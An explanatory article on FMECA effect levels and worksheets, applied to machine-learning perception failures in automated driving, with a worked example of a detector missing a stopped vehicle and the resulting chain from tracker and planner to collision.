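# Local, next-higher and end effects of machine-learning component failures in FMECA

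## The three effect levels and the worksheet that records them

Failure mode, effects and criticality analysis (FMECA) is a method for working out, component by component, how a system can fail and what would follow. An engineer takes one component or function (the item), lists the ways its output can go wrong (its failure modes), and traces the effects of each on the item itself, the assembly it belongs to, and the whole system. The engineer then ranks the failure modes by how bad and how probable their consequences are. Without the ranking, the study is an FMEA. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *FMEA/FMECA*, a guidance page for safety engineers, the method is mainly used to verify that no single component failure can cause a catastrophic failure of the system.

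FMECA comes from the US military. The UK Ministry of Defence dates it to a procedure of November 1949, and NASA used it in the Apollo programme in the 1960s. The best-known statement of the three effect levels is in the US Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980), which engineers cite as MIL-STD-1629A. The Reliability Analysis Center's handbook *Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis (FMECA)* (1993) described the standard's procedures as still the most widely accepted in military and commercial industry.

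MIL-STD-1629A is no longer in force. A catalogue entry, Standards.ie's *MIL-STD-1629 Revision A:1980* (1980), gives the withdrawal date as 4 August 1998 and names no successor. The Defense Standardization Council (2011) lists it under "Canceled Without Replacement", and nobody may reinstate it without the council's approval. FMECA is still in use, however. GlobalSpec's catalogue lists a May 2019 update to the US military's template for ordering a FMECA under contract, and the Goddard Space Flight Center has its own handbook, NASA's *GSFC-HDBK-8004* (2024).

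The current international standard for general use is IEC 60812, the International Electrotechnical Commission's *Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA and FMECA)* (2018). It covers hardware, software and processes that include human action, but has no specific guidance for safety work. Carmakers can use SAE International's *Potential Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA)* (2026), known as J1739, and other industries can use SAE's *Recommended Failure Modes and Effects Analysis (FMEA) Practices for Non-Automobile Applications*. IEC 60812 costs 365 Swiss francs and MIL-STD-1629A is free online, which may partly explain why people still often use the older standard.

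### Items, indenture levels and the three effects

The Department of Defense defines a failure mode as the manner in which a failure is observed. In the Reliability Analysis Center's transistor example, a crack in the silicon is the mechanism, and the open circuit that an engineer would measure between two of the terminals is the mode. A failure mode therefore appears at the item's output, where the item connects to others, and analysts record its cause separately.

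Indenture levels are the layers in the breakdown of a system, from the whole system at the top to its simplest parts at the bottom. The Reliability Analysis Center gives a typical breakdown for a military aircraft: the aircraft, its radar or radio, the receiver or transmitter inside that, a circuit board, and a transistor on the board. Failure means something different at each level. A power transistor fails when it does not amplify a signal and pass it on, while a bomber fails when it cannot deliver its bombs to the target.

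A failure mode's *local effect* is its consequence for the operation, function or status of the item under analysis. Its *next-higher effect* is its consequence for the items one indenture level up. Its *end effect* is its consequence for the highest indenture level, usually the whole system.

The analyst still has to choose which level counts as the top, and that choice changes the end effect. One of the Reliability Analysis Center's worked examples is an aircraft radio receiver through which the pilot hears the control tower. The handbook puts the complete communication system, tower and aircraft together, at the top, so a dead amplifier in the receiver has an end effect on communication between the tower and the pilot. As the handbook points out, the analyst could equally have put the receiver at the top. The end effect of the same fault would then be that the receiver makes no sound.

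### The worksheet, column by column

Analysts record the study on a worksheet, with one row for each failure mode. The UK Ministry of Defence reproduces part of a real worksheet for a ship's ballast system, the tanks and pipes that take on seawater to keep the ship steady. The first item is a sea chest, a recess in the hull through which the water enters. The original sheet has a single effect column and lists everything from empty tanks to strain on the hull in one cell. The row below puts this item under the headings of MIL-STD-1629A. The function, cause, local effect and severity category are illustrative additions, because the original has no entries for the first three and uses its own criticality scale.

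| Column | What the analyst enters | Entry for the sea chest |
|---|---|---|
| Identification number | A reference that ties the row to a block on the system diagram | 1BF |
| Item | The name of the component or function | Sea chest |
| Function | What the item does, and for which neighbouring items | Admits seawater to the ballast pipes |
| Failure mode and cause | How the output goes wrong, with all probable independent causes | Blockage; debris on the grid |
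| Mission phase or operational mode | What the system is doing when the failure occurs | Filling ballast tanks under gravity |
| Local effect | The consequence for the item | No water enters through this chest |
| Next-higher effect | The consequence one level up | Ballast system does not fill the tanks |
| End effect | The consequence for the top level | Ship is less stable, heel or trim changes, hull stresses rise |
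| Failure detection method | How the operator would find out | Valve position indicators, tank level gauges; the ship's angle, if severe |
| Compensating provisions | Design features or operator actions that cancel or reduce the effect | Three other sea chests; crew clean the chest with steam |
| Severity | The class of the worst potential consequence | III |
| Remarks | Anything that clarifies another column | Slow action by the crew could affect several tanks |

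To fill the failure-mode column, the analyst checks the item's outputs against a list of prompts from the Department of Defense. The prompts cover operating too early, failing to start on time, working only intermittently, failing to stop on time, losing output, giving degraded output, and anything peculiar to the system.

The local effect looks redundant in this row, since "no water enters" only restates the blockage, but under the standard the local effect may be the failure mode itself. The column still gives the analyst a basis for judging compensating provisions and recommending corrections. If a sensor stops sending data and also drains the battery, the drain belongs in the column too, because the standard includes second-order effects on the item.

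The detection column records what the operator would notice. If the operator would notice nothing, the analyst must state whether the hidden failure endangers people or the mission. Compensating provisions can be design features, such as a redundant item, an alarm, a relief device or a backup mode, or they can be operator actions. The Department of Defense also requires the analyst to consider what happens if the operator responds to an abnormal signal with a likely but wrong action.

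Severity has four categories:

- **Category I, catastrophic:** the failure may cause death or the loss of the weapon system (an aircraft, a tank, a ship).
- **Category II, critical:** it may cause severe injury, major property damage, or system damage serious enough to lose the mission.
- **Category III, marginal:** it may cause minor injury or minor damage that delays or degrades the mission, or makes the system unavailable.
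- **Category IV, minor:** it causes no injury or damage, only unscheduled maintenance or repair.

Outside the armed forces, people adapt these severity categories to their own systems. For a home furnace controller, for example, the Reliability Analysis Center defines Category I as the loss of the furnace or the building.

The severity category follows the worst potential consequence, but analysts can differ on how far to trace the consequences. The ballast sheet stops at trouble with several tanks, which is roughly a III. A more pessimistic analyst could carry "less stable" on to a capsize and write I, and the definition, which turns on the damage "that could ultimately occur", gives no reason to stop earlier. The same sheet gives a *partial* blockage a lower ranking because the crew can detect it and the ship has other sea chests. MIL-STD-1629A leaves less room for lowering severity on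 account of safeguards, since it lists them in a separate column and bases severity on the worst case. The later criticality step tempers the worst case by having the analyst estimate how probable the named consequence is once the failure has happened (the effect probability, β).

As an exception, an analyst who does not know the effects at higher levels may apply the severity categories to the level under analysis. This helps people who build parts for systems they do not know, but a category III on a supplier's worksheet may then not mean the same thing as a category III on the vehicle maker's.

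### One sheet for each level

The Department of Defense requires a separate worksheet, or group of worksheets, for each indenture level. Where a replaceable module performs some of the functions on a diagram, the analyst carries out a separate FMEA of its internals, treating the module as a whole system. To link the worksheets, the analyst uses the effects found at the module's inputs and outputs to describe its failure modes on the worksheet for the level above.

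The radar from the ladder makes this concrete. Suppose that a power transistor in the transmitter's output amplifier fails with an open circuit. On the parts sheet the item is the transistor, the failure mode is the open circuit, and the next-higher effect is that the amplifier delivers no signal to the antenna. On the sheet above, the item is the amplifier. "No signal to the antenna" is now its failure mode, and the open transistor has become the cause. One sheet further up, the silent amplifier is itself a cause of whatever the transmitter fails to do. (Automotive FMEA builds on the same sliding relation, with a three-part chain of cause, failure mode and effect.)

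"Local" and "next-higher" therefore describe where an event stands relative to the item in the row, not properties of the event itself. Two analysts who disagree about whether an event is a failure mode or an effect may have different worksheets in mind. Asking which item the row is about will settle a fair number of these disputes, but not those where people disagree about what the levels are.

A second group of rules concerns how many things may go wrong at once. The default is one. For each row the analyst treats the failure as the only one in the system, and everything else works as designed. The Department of Defense makes exceptions:

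- If nobody could detect the failure, the analyst has to go on and ask what a second failure would do on top of it, where the pair could be catastrophic or critical.
- The analyst must also identify passive and multiple failures that could lead to catastrophic or critical conditions.
- For a safety, redundant or backup item, the analysis has to include the failure conditions that created the need for it.

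The last of these is included because a safety device does nothing until something else goes wrong. A relief valve that has stuck shut, for example, has no effect in normal operation, so a strict single-failure analysis would omit it. The vessel bursts only if the pressure also exceeds the limit. The analyst may record the burst as the end effect of the stuck valve, but must mark it on the worksheet as the result of a double failure. Without the mark, a reader would think the stuck valve could burst the vessel by itself.

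These exceptions cover only some combinations of failures. The Reliability Analysis Center concedes that working through every combination would take too much time and money, and recommends fault tree analysis for that purpose. Fault tree analysis starts from the accident and works back through the combinations of causes that could produce it. The UK Ministry of Defence lists overlooked combinations as a disadvantage of FMEA. It adds that most accidents have a significant human or external contribution, which an FMEA does not usually include as a failure mode.

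### How far down to go, and by parts or by functions

An analyst could in principle continue down to every resistor, so the Department of Defense gives three guidelines for the lowest level. The first is that the analysis should go as low as the project's list of items for logistic support planning. The other two depend on severity. For items in Category I or II, the analysis goes down to the lowest level at which items still receive one of those categories. For items in Category III or IV, it stops at the level where maintenance crews repair or replace things. The severity guidelines are somewhat circular, since nobody knows an item's category before analysing it. In practice, the analyst can start near the top and go deeper only where the consequences are serious. An appendix to the standard adds that a rougher analysis in time to influence the design is worth more than a detailed one that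 arrives late.

Analysts can also decide what counts as an item in two ways. In the *hardware approach*, the analyst lists physical parts from the drawings and asks how each could fail, normally working from the bottom up. This needs a finished design, with schematics and a parts list. In the *functional approach*, the analyst lists what each item is supposed to do, treats those functions as outputs, and asks how each could go wrong, normally working from the top down. This suits systems too complex to analyze part by part, and early designs, when engineers know there will be an amplifier but not which one. Either approach can start at any level, and engineers often combine them on complex systems, using functions at the upper levels and parts at the lower.

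### Learned components and the driving chain

A learned component is a system part whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules an engineer wrote. The standard example is automated driving, where a common design has four stages that pass information along.

The *detector* takes a camera image or a laser scanner's distance measurements and produces a list of objects, each with a box around it, a label such as "car" or "pedestrian", and usually a confidence score. Engineers set a threshold, and the software discards objects that score below it. Training typically uses images in which people have drawn and labeled the boxes by hand.

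The *tracker* links detections over time by matching each new box to an object already on its list. It estimates each object's speed and direction from its successive positions. Trackers commonly keep an object on the list briefly after detections stop, and require more than one detection before accepting a new object. The *planner*, which may be learned or hand-written, uses the tracked objects to choose the vehicle's path and speed. The *brakes*, steering and motor carry out that choice.

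The prompts for failure modes apply quite well to the detector, though other parts of the method apply less well. Loss of output is a missed detection, where a car is present but the detector reports nothing. Operation at the wrong time is a false detection, where the detector reports an object that is not there. Intermittent operation is a box that comes and goes from frame to frame, and degraded output is a box in the wrong place or with the wrong label.

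A functional FMEA can include software, although the scope clause of MIL-STD-1629A states, "This standard does not apply to software." Even under that standard, the Reliability Analysis Center listed software specifications among the things an analyst needs for a functional FMEA, and the IEC explicitly includes software. The hardware approach does not transfer to a neural network, because the network's "parts" are its weights, often many millions of numbers, and no single weight has a function to write in the function column. For the same reason, the guideline for serious failures, to continue to lower levels while items still fall in Category I or II, is of little use below the detector. Few items there have separate functions to analyse, so the detector is usually the lowest level in the analysis.

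A harder problem is that a model can give a wrong output when nothing is broken. The Department of Defense lists the causes of failure as physical and chemical processes, design and quality defects, misapplied parts "or other processes". A detector that misses a car in fog has not worn out, and its software has not changed. It may find the car in the next frame. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) gives several reasons for such errors. The training data may have gaps, the human labels may be wrong, and training tends to favour common cases over rare ones. A model may also come to depend on an accidental correlation, as when a system for telling bears from dogs relied on snow in the background. Errors can also come from distribution shift, a mismatch between the training data and what the system meets in use. All of these probably belong on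 the worksheet as design defects, but they are unusual ones because they show only in certain scenes and no inspection of the parts would find them.

It is also unclear when the detector has failed. Under the standard, analysts define failure in advance through performance parameters and allowable limits for each output. The National Academies conclude that perception systems built with machine learning will never be perfect, and that the data engineers use to specify them will always be incomplete. A realistic specification therefore has to tolerate some misses. If it allows one in a thousand, a detector that misses one car in a thousand is within its limits and, by the letter of the rule, has not failed. Yet an analyst would want to trace the effects of that miss. It seems sensible to define failure for the single object (a car was there and the detector reported none) and leave the average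 miss rate to the criticality step.

The detection column is also hard to fill in. A detector that misses a car raises no alarm, because nothing in its output indicates the miss. If no other sensor or monitor catches it, the miss is an undetectable failure in the standard's sense, and the analyst has to consider a second failure in combination with it. Designers do add monitors, such as one that checks whether the vehicle is still in the weather and on the roads it was built for. The National Academies warn that a monitor that relies on a learned component will make errors of its own. The same fog could also defeat both the detector and the monitor, so an analyst who treats their failures as independent will underestimate how often they occur together.

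Then there is the word "higher". Detector, tracker, planner and brakes form a sequence, and none of them contains another. In most diagrams the tracker would sit beside the detector, inside a perception system, and not above it. On a strict reading of the definitions, the row for a missed car is therefore:

- local effect: the detector leaves the car out of its list;
- next-higher effect: the perception system hands over a picture of the road without the car;
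- end effect: the vehicle does not brake and hits it, Category I.

An analyst who follows the flow of information would instead record the next-higher effect as the tracker never starting a track for the car. The analyst would then have to either cover the planner and the brakes within the end effect, without separate entries, or give them their own worksheets.

The sea chest had a mild form of the same ambiguity, since water runs from the chest to the tanks but the tanks do not contain the chest, though it made little difference there. In the driving chain, the tracker and the planner determine whether the system recovers from a missed detection or crashes, and a row that skips them has no place to record how they responded.

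## A missed stopped vehicle, from detector to collision

A self-driving car travels at 15 m/s (54 km/h) towards a stationary vehicle 117.5 m ahead in its lane, and its detector omits that vehicle from every object list. After 7.8 seconds the car hits the vehicle, still at 15 m/s.

The speed and the distance come from Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, who use them to work out how long a car can go without braking before a crash becomes possible. At a comfortable 1 m/s², a car needs 112.5 m to stop from 15 m/s. The planner in their model aims to stop 5 m short of the obstacle, so 117.5 m is the last point at which gentle braking is enough. From there on the planner keeps recalculating the deceleration it needs from the speed *v* and the remaining distance *d*:

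required braking = v² / (2 × (d − 5))

If the calculated deceleration is below 1 m/s², the car does not brake and may speed up again to 15 m/s. If it is above 8 m/s², the car brakes at its limit of 8 m/s². A missed detection that delays braking therefore leads to harder braking, and to a crash only if the delay lasts too long.

### Three linked worksheets

The breakdown has three levels. The vehicle is at the top. Below it are the perception system, the planner and the brakes. Inside the perception system are a camera, the detector, the tracker and a forward radar. (The radar is an addition, since Czarnecki and Kuwajima's model has only one sensor.)

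The table below shows one row from each of three worksheets side by side, with the worksheet columns as table rows. The entries are illustrative and are not taken from any published FMECA.

| Column | Detector sheet | Perception-system sheet | Vehicle sheet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item | Object detector | Perception system | Vehicle |
| Function | Lists the objects in each camera frame | Gives the planner the tracked objects around the car | Carries people without hitting anything |
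| Failure mode | Missed detection: stationary vehicle not in the list | Stationary vehicle not among the tracked objects | No braking for a stationary vehicle ahead |
| Cause | Gap in the training data, exposed by fog or an odd shape | Missed detection that no other source makes good | Perception system omits the stationary vehicle |
| Operational mode | Automated driving at 15 m/s | Same | Same |
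| Local effect | Detector's list shows an empty lane | Perception system reports a clear lane | Car keeps its speed |
| Next-higher effect | Perception system omits the stationary vehicle | Vehicle does not brake | None, as this is the top level |
| End effect | Collision at up to 15 m/s | Same | Same |
| Failure detection method | None | Camera and radar disagree | A driver, if there is one, looks ahead |
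| Compensating provisions | Tracker carries a known object through a short gap; radar | Separate emergency braking with its own sensor | Driver brakes |
| Severity | I | I | I |

Each sheet's failure mode becomes a cause on the sheet above, and its next-higher effect becomes the failure mode there. On the detector sheet, the next-higher effect of the missed detection is "Perception system omits the stationary vehicle". One sheet up, that omission is the failure mode and the missed detection is its cause. On the sheet above that, the omission is the cause and the failure mode is that the car does not brake. The end effect and the severity category are the same on all three sheets.

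In the perception-system row, the next-higher effect (the vehicle does not brake) and the end effect (the collision) both happen to the vehicle, so the definitions of the levels do not separate them. They are still different events, because a car that fails to brake on an empty road harms nobody. One remedy is to add the traffic scene as a level above the vehicle, much as the Reliability Analysis Center put the control tower and the aircraft together at the top of its radio example. The collision then has its own level, and the analysis includes the people in the stationary vehicle, who are left out if the automated car is the top level.

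The number of failures needed for a collision depends on whether the car has a radar that reports stationary vehicles. Under the single-failure rule, the analyst assumes that everything except the item being analyzed works as designed. A working tracker still drops an object after enough missed frames, so in a car without radar, a long miss by the detector can cause the collision on its own. A working radar reports the stopped vehicle, provided its software does not discard returns from stationary objects, and the effects of the miss then stop at the perception system. In a car with such a radar, the collision requires two failures, and the analyst has to mark it that way. The rule on undetectable failures still requires the analyst to consider the second failure.

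Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, defines a safety-related failure as a wrong model output that later processing does not compensate for well enough to prevent an unsafe action. By that definition, a missed detection is an error but not a safety-related failure if the tracker compensates for it. Under the military standard, analysts still list the miss on the worksheet as a failure mode and enter the tracker as a compensating provision. The military practice seems better for a worksheet because, if somebody later replaces the tracker, the row shows what depended on it.

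### The tracker as its own level

The provisions column lists the tracker but doesn't show how it works. In Czarnecki and Kuwajima's model, the tracker keeps reporting an object until the detector has missed it for a set number of consecutive frames. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) gives figures for a similar case, a stopped car ahead. Its tracker loses the car after nine consecutive misses, so a run of eight has no effect on the planner. Five more misses after the ninth, fourteen in all, lead to a collision.

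To record this on the worksheet, the analyst can change the breakdown so that each stage counts as the level above the stage that sends it information. The tracker is then the level above the detector, and the planner is the level above the tracker. The next table, also illustrative, shows how the detector's row changes.

| Entry | Tracker inside the perception system | Tracker as the next level | Change |
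|---|---|---|---|
| Item, failure mode, cause | Detector; missed detection; training gap | Same | Stays |
| Local effect | Detector's list shows an empty lane | Same | Stays |
| Next-higher effect | Perception system omits the stationary vehicle | Fewer than nine misses in a row: tracker keeps the vehicle. Nine or more: tracker drops it | Changes and splits in two |
| Omission of the vehicle from the tracked objects | Next-higher effect of the detector's failure | Failure mode on the tracker's own sheet | Moves up a sheet |
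| Tracker's memory for objects | Compensating provision | Part of the tracker's normal function | Leaves the provisions column |
| Radar | Compensating provision on the detector sheet | Compensating provision on the tracker sheet, if its data join there | Moves up a sheet |
| End effect, severity | Collision; I | Same | Stays |

The local effect is defined at the item and the end effect at the top of the system, so inserting a layer between them changes neither. Two analysts with different diagrams of the same car should therefore agree on the local and end effects. If they disagree about the next-higher effect, the reason is probably that their diagrams differ.

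Giving the tracker a level also exposes a distinction that the original row blurred. A tracker can carry an object through a gap only if it already has a track for that object. If the detector has never reported the stationary vehicle, the tracker has nothing to carry, and the nine frames of grace do not exist. "Never detected" and "detected, then lost" deserve separate rows. (A tracker can also do harm of its own by discarding an object's history, as happened before the Uber crash in Tempe in 2018.)

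This approach needs extra sheets and loosens the meaning of "higher" to "later in the chain", but engineers have practical reasons to use it. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) points out that a detector's test results do not by themselves show which driving scenarios are dangerous, because tracking, the merging of sensor data and motion planning lie between the detector and the car's behaviour. The paper calls for a safety target on missed objects, set as a minimum share of the real cars in the test data that must reach the motion planner. Such a target applies where the tracker passes its output to the planner, so it already allows for short misses that the tracker fills in.

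### Does the miss change the planner's decision?

Most missed detections are harmless. A detector may miss a parked car two streets away several times a minute, and no one would want a worksheet row for each. Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022), in *MTBF Model for AVs*, offer a test for sorting them. They count a perception error as safety-relevant when, and only when, it alters what the planner decides about safety, either by causing an unnecessary emergency manoeuvre or by preventing a necessary one. For a missed or misplaced vehicle ahead, they turn this into a comparison of three distances:

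perceived distance > required safe distance > real distance

The car is too close, but the planner's information puts it at a safe distance. When the detector misses an object entirely, the perceived distance counts as infinite.

On a worksheet with the planner as a level, this test determines whether the miss has any effect at that level. An analyst can use it to justify leaving out a missed car parked two streets away. Oboril and colleagues also use it to estimate how often a car will crash. They multiply the rate of safety-relevant errors by the share of time in which traffic is such that an error would cause a collision. In drone recordings of German motorways, that share was about a fifth for missed vehicles. The multiplication assumes that errors and dangerous traffic are independent, so the estimate may be too low if, say, spray from dense traffic also blinds the sensors.

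The test leaves out how hard the car must brake if the detector misses the stationary vehicle from the start and then finds it. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) scores missed objects by the peak braking that the miss would make necessary. The table applies its formula, with its reaction time of 0.3 seconds, to the 15 m/s example. The last column applies the test of Oboril and colleagues, taking the safe distance as 21.6 m (half a second of reaction, then braking at 8 m/s²).

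| Length of the miss | Distance left | Braking needed to avoid contact | Class on Kaul and colleagues' scale | Emergency decision changed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 117.5 m | 1.0 m/s² | Safe | No |
| 3 s | 72.5 m | 1.7 m/s² | Safe | No |
| 5 s | 42.5 m | 3.0 m/s² | Moderate | No |
| 6 s | 27.5 m | 4.9 m/s² | Critical | No |
| 6.5 s | 20.0 m | 7.3 m/s² | Imminent | Yes |

Under the definition, the miss is not safety-relevant for the first 6.4 seconds because no emergency manoeuvre is due. By the end of that time, the car has lost nearly all its margin, and a wet road or a driver following closely behind could turn a hard stop into an accident. With a more cautious formula for the safe distance, the miss would be classified as safety-relevant earlier, but the car would still lose some margin before then.

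A braking score also has weaknesses. Kaul and colleagues found that 65% to 93% of errors in two driving datasets fell below their thresholds for critical errors, which supports the idea that most misses are harmless. In one of the datasets, however, about 90% of the missed cars that scored as critical were not in the detecting car's path. The filter that selects possible collisions ignores lanes, so it includes oncoming traffic on the other side of the road. The score is good for finding cases that deserve a closer look, and Kaul and colleagues recommend it for that purpose, not for certifying safety.

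Oboril and colleagues acknowledge a different gap in their model, which treats every frame as a new situation. One miss lasting 500 frames therefore counts the same as 100 misses of five frames each. A tracker that bridges nine frames would cover the short misses, but the long one could kill someone. In their demonstration, a research-grade laser-scanner detector made three severe misses in 1.4 hours of recordings, lasting 17 frames in total. The model counts 17 errors, or about 12 an hour (the paper prints "per second"), and estimates a serious collision every 0.4 hours. Counting three errors instead would raise the interval to more than two hours. Neither figure is a good guide to real cars, which combine several sensors, but the counting rule alone changes the result by a factor of nearly six.

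Whether a change in detections changes the driving decision also depends on the planner. Pham Cong and Luong (2026), in *The Decision Value of Perception Compute*, ran a detector at low and high image resolution and fed both sets of detections to the same planners. Switching resolution changed one published planner's safety score in 45 of 1,440 driving situations and another's in only 5. Elsewhere in their data, the switch changed the results of two driving systems on the same 79 frames, and in 40 of those the higher resolution helped one system and harmed the other. In one example, nearly the reverse of the stopped-vehicle case, the higher resolution let the detector find a bus it had missed. But the estimated position put the bus in the car's path when it was actually to one side, and the car braked hard unnecessarily.

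Safety relevance therefore depends on both the detector and the planner. If the manufacturer updates the planner, the analyst has to review the detector's rows again, even if the detector hasn't changed. A changed decision also doesn't reliably predict the outcome. When Pham Cong and Luong let simulated drives run on for eight seconds, the single-step result correctly predicted the direction of the effect in 57% of the 70 cases that made a difference, which is not statistically distinguishable from chance in their data.

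The test can also fail to expose a weakness in the detector when there are several objects. If two stopped cars block the road side by side, missing one of them doesn't change the planner's decision, because it already brakes for the other. The miss therefore passes the test, and the weakness stays off the worksheet. *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) avoids this by counting an object as decision-relevant if that object alone would require braking, so both stopped cars count.

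The test is still useful as a first filter, as long as analysts don't enter "no effect" in the next-higher column for a miss that it labels "not safety-relevant". A more accurate entry for a five-second miss of the stationary vehicle would be "planner starts braking late; required deceleration triples".

### Working back from the crash

All of the worksheets so far start with a failure and trace its effects. Czarnecki and Kuwajima work backwards from the injury. They ask what the car would have to do to cause it, and then what each module would have to get wrong for the car to do that.

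The approach grew out of a gap in safety arguments. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier template with a sample claim about the whole vehicle (at most 89 crashes per million miles) and another about a component (a detector that identifies traffic lights in 87% of the images that contain them), but no argument connecting the two. The paper proposes connecting them through patterns of errors over time, for instance all drives in which the detector misses something within 20 m in at least 30% of the frames.

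STEAM, the SOTIF Temporal Error and Failure Model, generalises that idea. SOTIF, or "safety of the intended functionality", is the subject of the standard ISO 21448 and covers harm from systems that have not broken down but are not good enough for the situation, which is how a detector usually fails. STEAM adds time to the standard's account of cause and effect. A *hazardous behaviour pattern* specifies how much the vehicle must deviate from its intended behaviour, and for how long, before harm can follow. A *hazardous error pattern* does the same for a module's output. One missed frame is an error, but it is not normally part of a hazardous pattern.

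MoSAFE is the method for finding the patterns. For the stationary vehicle it goes as follows:

1. **From harm to behaviour.** The analyst builds a simple model of the car, the planner and the obstacle, then switches the braking off for various periods and calculates the impact speed. Crash statistics turn impact speeds into injury classes. The result is a hazardous behaviour pattern: at least so many seconds without braking during the approach.
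2. **From behaviour to the tracker.** The analyst asks which errors at the planner's input would produce that pattern. With this planner the answer is simple, because the car fails to brake in exactly those moments when the stationary vehicle is missing from the tracker's output. The two patterns are identical.
3. **From the tracker to the detector.** The tracker can bridge misses but never adds any. To leave the planner without the vehicle for 19 time steps, the detector must therefore have missed it in at least 19 frames. This condition is necessary for a crash but not sufficient, since the tracker may bridge some of the misses.
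4. **Stop at the learned component.** Nobody can calculate which images make a neural network miss a vehicle. The analyst instead tests the detector on recorded data and estimates how often the hazardous pattern occurs in each kind of weather and road.

The reasoning in steps 2 and 3 comes from program verification, where a *weakest precondition* is the broadest condition on a program's input that guarantees a certain result. Czarnecki and Kuwajima arrange the results as a fault tree whose nodes are patterns over time. A worksheet can use the same results in the opposite direction, with the pattern at the detector as a failure mode, the pattern at the tracker as its next-higher effect, the time without braking as the effect on the vehicle, and the collision as the end effect.

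The first step produces a table that links the total time without braking to the worst possible injury. Its severity classes come from ISO 26262, the automotive functional safety standard: S0 means no injuries, S1 light or moderate injuries, S2 severe injuries that the victim will probably survive, and S3 injuries that the victim may not survive.

| Total time without braking | Worst possible impact speed | Worst possible severity |
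|---|---|---|
| Less than 1.97 s | No impact | No crash |
| 1.97 to 2.29 s | Up to 5.3 m/s | S0 |
| 2.29 to 2.76 s | 5.3 to 7.8 m/s | S1 |
| 2.76 to 3.57 s | 7.8 to 10.3 m/s | S2 |
| More than 3.57 s | 10.3 to 15 m/s | S3 |

The figures hold only under the model's assumptions. The car accelerates at 1 m/s² whenever it is below 15 m/s and not braking, and it can always brake at 8 m/s². The system has exact values for its speed and distance and reacts without delay. The injuries are those of belted front-seat occupants in the approaching car. Czarnecki and Kuwajima also assume that the occupants' change in speed equals the full impact speed. This is pessimistic, because in a collision with a vehicle of equal mass the change is about half that.

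The last threshold looks wrong. Solving the model's equations reproduces 1.97, 2.29 and 2.76 seconds, but for an impact at 10.3 m/s it gives about 3.37 seconds and not 3.57. This is easy to check by hand. A car on the gentle braking curve is doing 6.93 m/s when it is 29 m from the stationary vehicle. If it stops braking there and accelerates at 1 m/s², it covers the 29 m in 3.37 seconds and arrives at 10.3 m/s. The difference is small, but it errs on the unsafe side. (The paper also gives the matching number of missed frames as 35 in one place and 36 in another.)

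### One failure mode, several end effects

Each threshold is the shortest interruption that could lead to a given result if it came at the worst moment, which is late in the approach. By the model's equations, the 1.97-second interruption is dangerous when the car has already slowed to about 2.5 m/s and is some 8 m from the stationary vehicle, because the car then speeds up into a gap too short for it to stop again. An interruption at the start of the approach can last almost 6.9 seconds without a collision, because the car has more than 100 m to cover first.

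Czarnecki and Kuwajima give an intermediate example in which two interruptions of 1.9 and 2.1 seconds lead to an impact at 6 m/s, which has severity S1. According to the table, four seconds of interruption could have led to S3. A single interruption of 2.39 seconds at the worst moment would have caused the same 6 m/s impact.

The one failure mode, "detector misses the stationary vehicle", can thus end in a normal stop, a harsh stop, a scrape or a death. MIL-STD-1629A has an answer, which is to take the worst potential consequence, enter Category I and leave the rest to the effect probability β. That is correct but not very informative, since β then has to absorb everything about how long the miss lasts and when it comes. The alternative is to split the row by duration:

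| Failure mode of the detector | End effect | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Misses the vehicle in fewer than 19 frames of the approach | Car stops, perhaps harshly | IV |
| Misses it in 19 to 27 frames | Possible impact, at worst S1 | III |
| Misses it in 28 frames or more | Possible impact, at worst S2 or S3 | I |

These rows are again illustrative. They assume ten frames a second and no help from the tracker, and they match S-classes to military categories only roughly. Splitting requires the analyst to know how often the detector misses the same vehicle in 19 or 28 frames of one approach, which an average miss rate does not show. Long runs of misses would be extremely rare if misses were independent from frame to frame, but a vehicle that is hard to recognise in one frame is usually still hard to recognise a tenth of a second later.

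Czarnecki and Kuwajima checked the method on a complete driving system in a detailed simulator. The system had a laser-scanner detector, a tracker that bridges nine missed frames and a simulated version of a real test car. After they fitted the method's model to this system, it predicted that up to 16 consecutive misses would be safe, seven plus the tracker's nine. They then deleted the stationary vehicle from the detector's output at the worst moment, 100 times for each length of gap. None of the runs with 23 missed frames ended in a collision, but 17% of those with 24 did, and all of those with 27. The prediction was conservative, mainly because the simulated car accelerated more gently during the gap than the model assumed.

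For a FMECA, these results are close to a direct measurement of β. At the worst moment, β is near 0 for a gap of 23 frames (no collisions in 100 runs is still consistent with a rate of up to about 3%), roughly 0.17 for 24 frames and close to 1 for 27. Because β changes this much over four frames, a single average β for "missed detection" would describe hardly any actual miss.

Other failure modes can have much milder effects, even at the same point in the chain. If the planner's commands are always 14% too weak, for example because the system underestimates the car's speed, the car overshoots its stopping point by less than 2.5 cm. Even braking at half the required level causes an overshoot of less than 2 m, within the 5 m of spare distance. The planner keeps recalculating, so it corrects a partial error as the car gets closer, but it cannot correct for a vehicle that is missing from its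 input.

A collision can also occur when the detector has detected the object. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) sorted the collisions of four planners by cause. Between 10.6% and 20.7% were with objects that the system had not detected, and 71% to 85% were with objects that it had. The proportions will differ between systems, but a FMECA that traced only the detector's failures would have missed most of those four planners' collisions. The analysis therefore also needs failure modes for the tracker and the planner.

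### Tables that skip the middle

Many published risk tables for automated driving omit intermediate effects. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) lists five weaknesses of neural networks in camera perception, including poor generalisation to unfamiliar conditions. Its hazard entry for poor generalisation is "Failure to detect objects in unseen conditions leads to collision", which puts the chain that took three worksheets above into a single cell.

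The table follows the hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) of ISO 26262 and is not an FMEA. In a HARA, analysts rate a dangerous event at the vehicle level by its severity, how often the car is in a situation where the event matters (exposure), and how well people could still prevent the harm (controllability). Pavlitska and colleagues rated the risks on their own judgement to find the weaknesses that most deserve attention. They did not set out to quantify how failures propagate.

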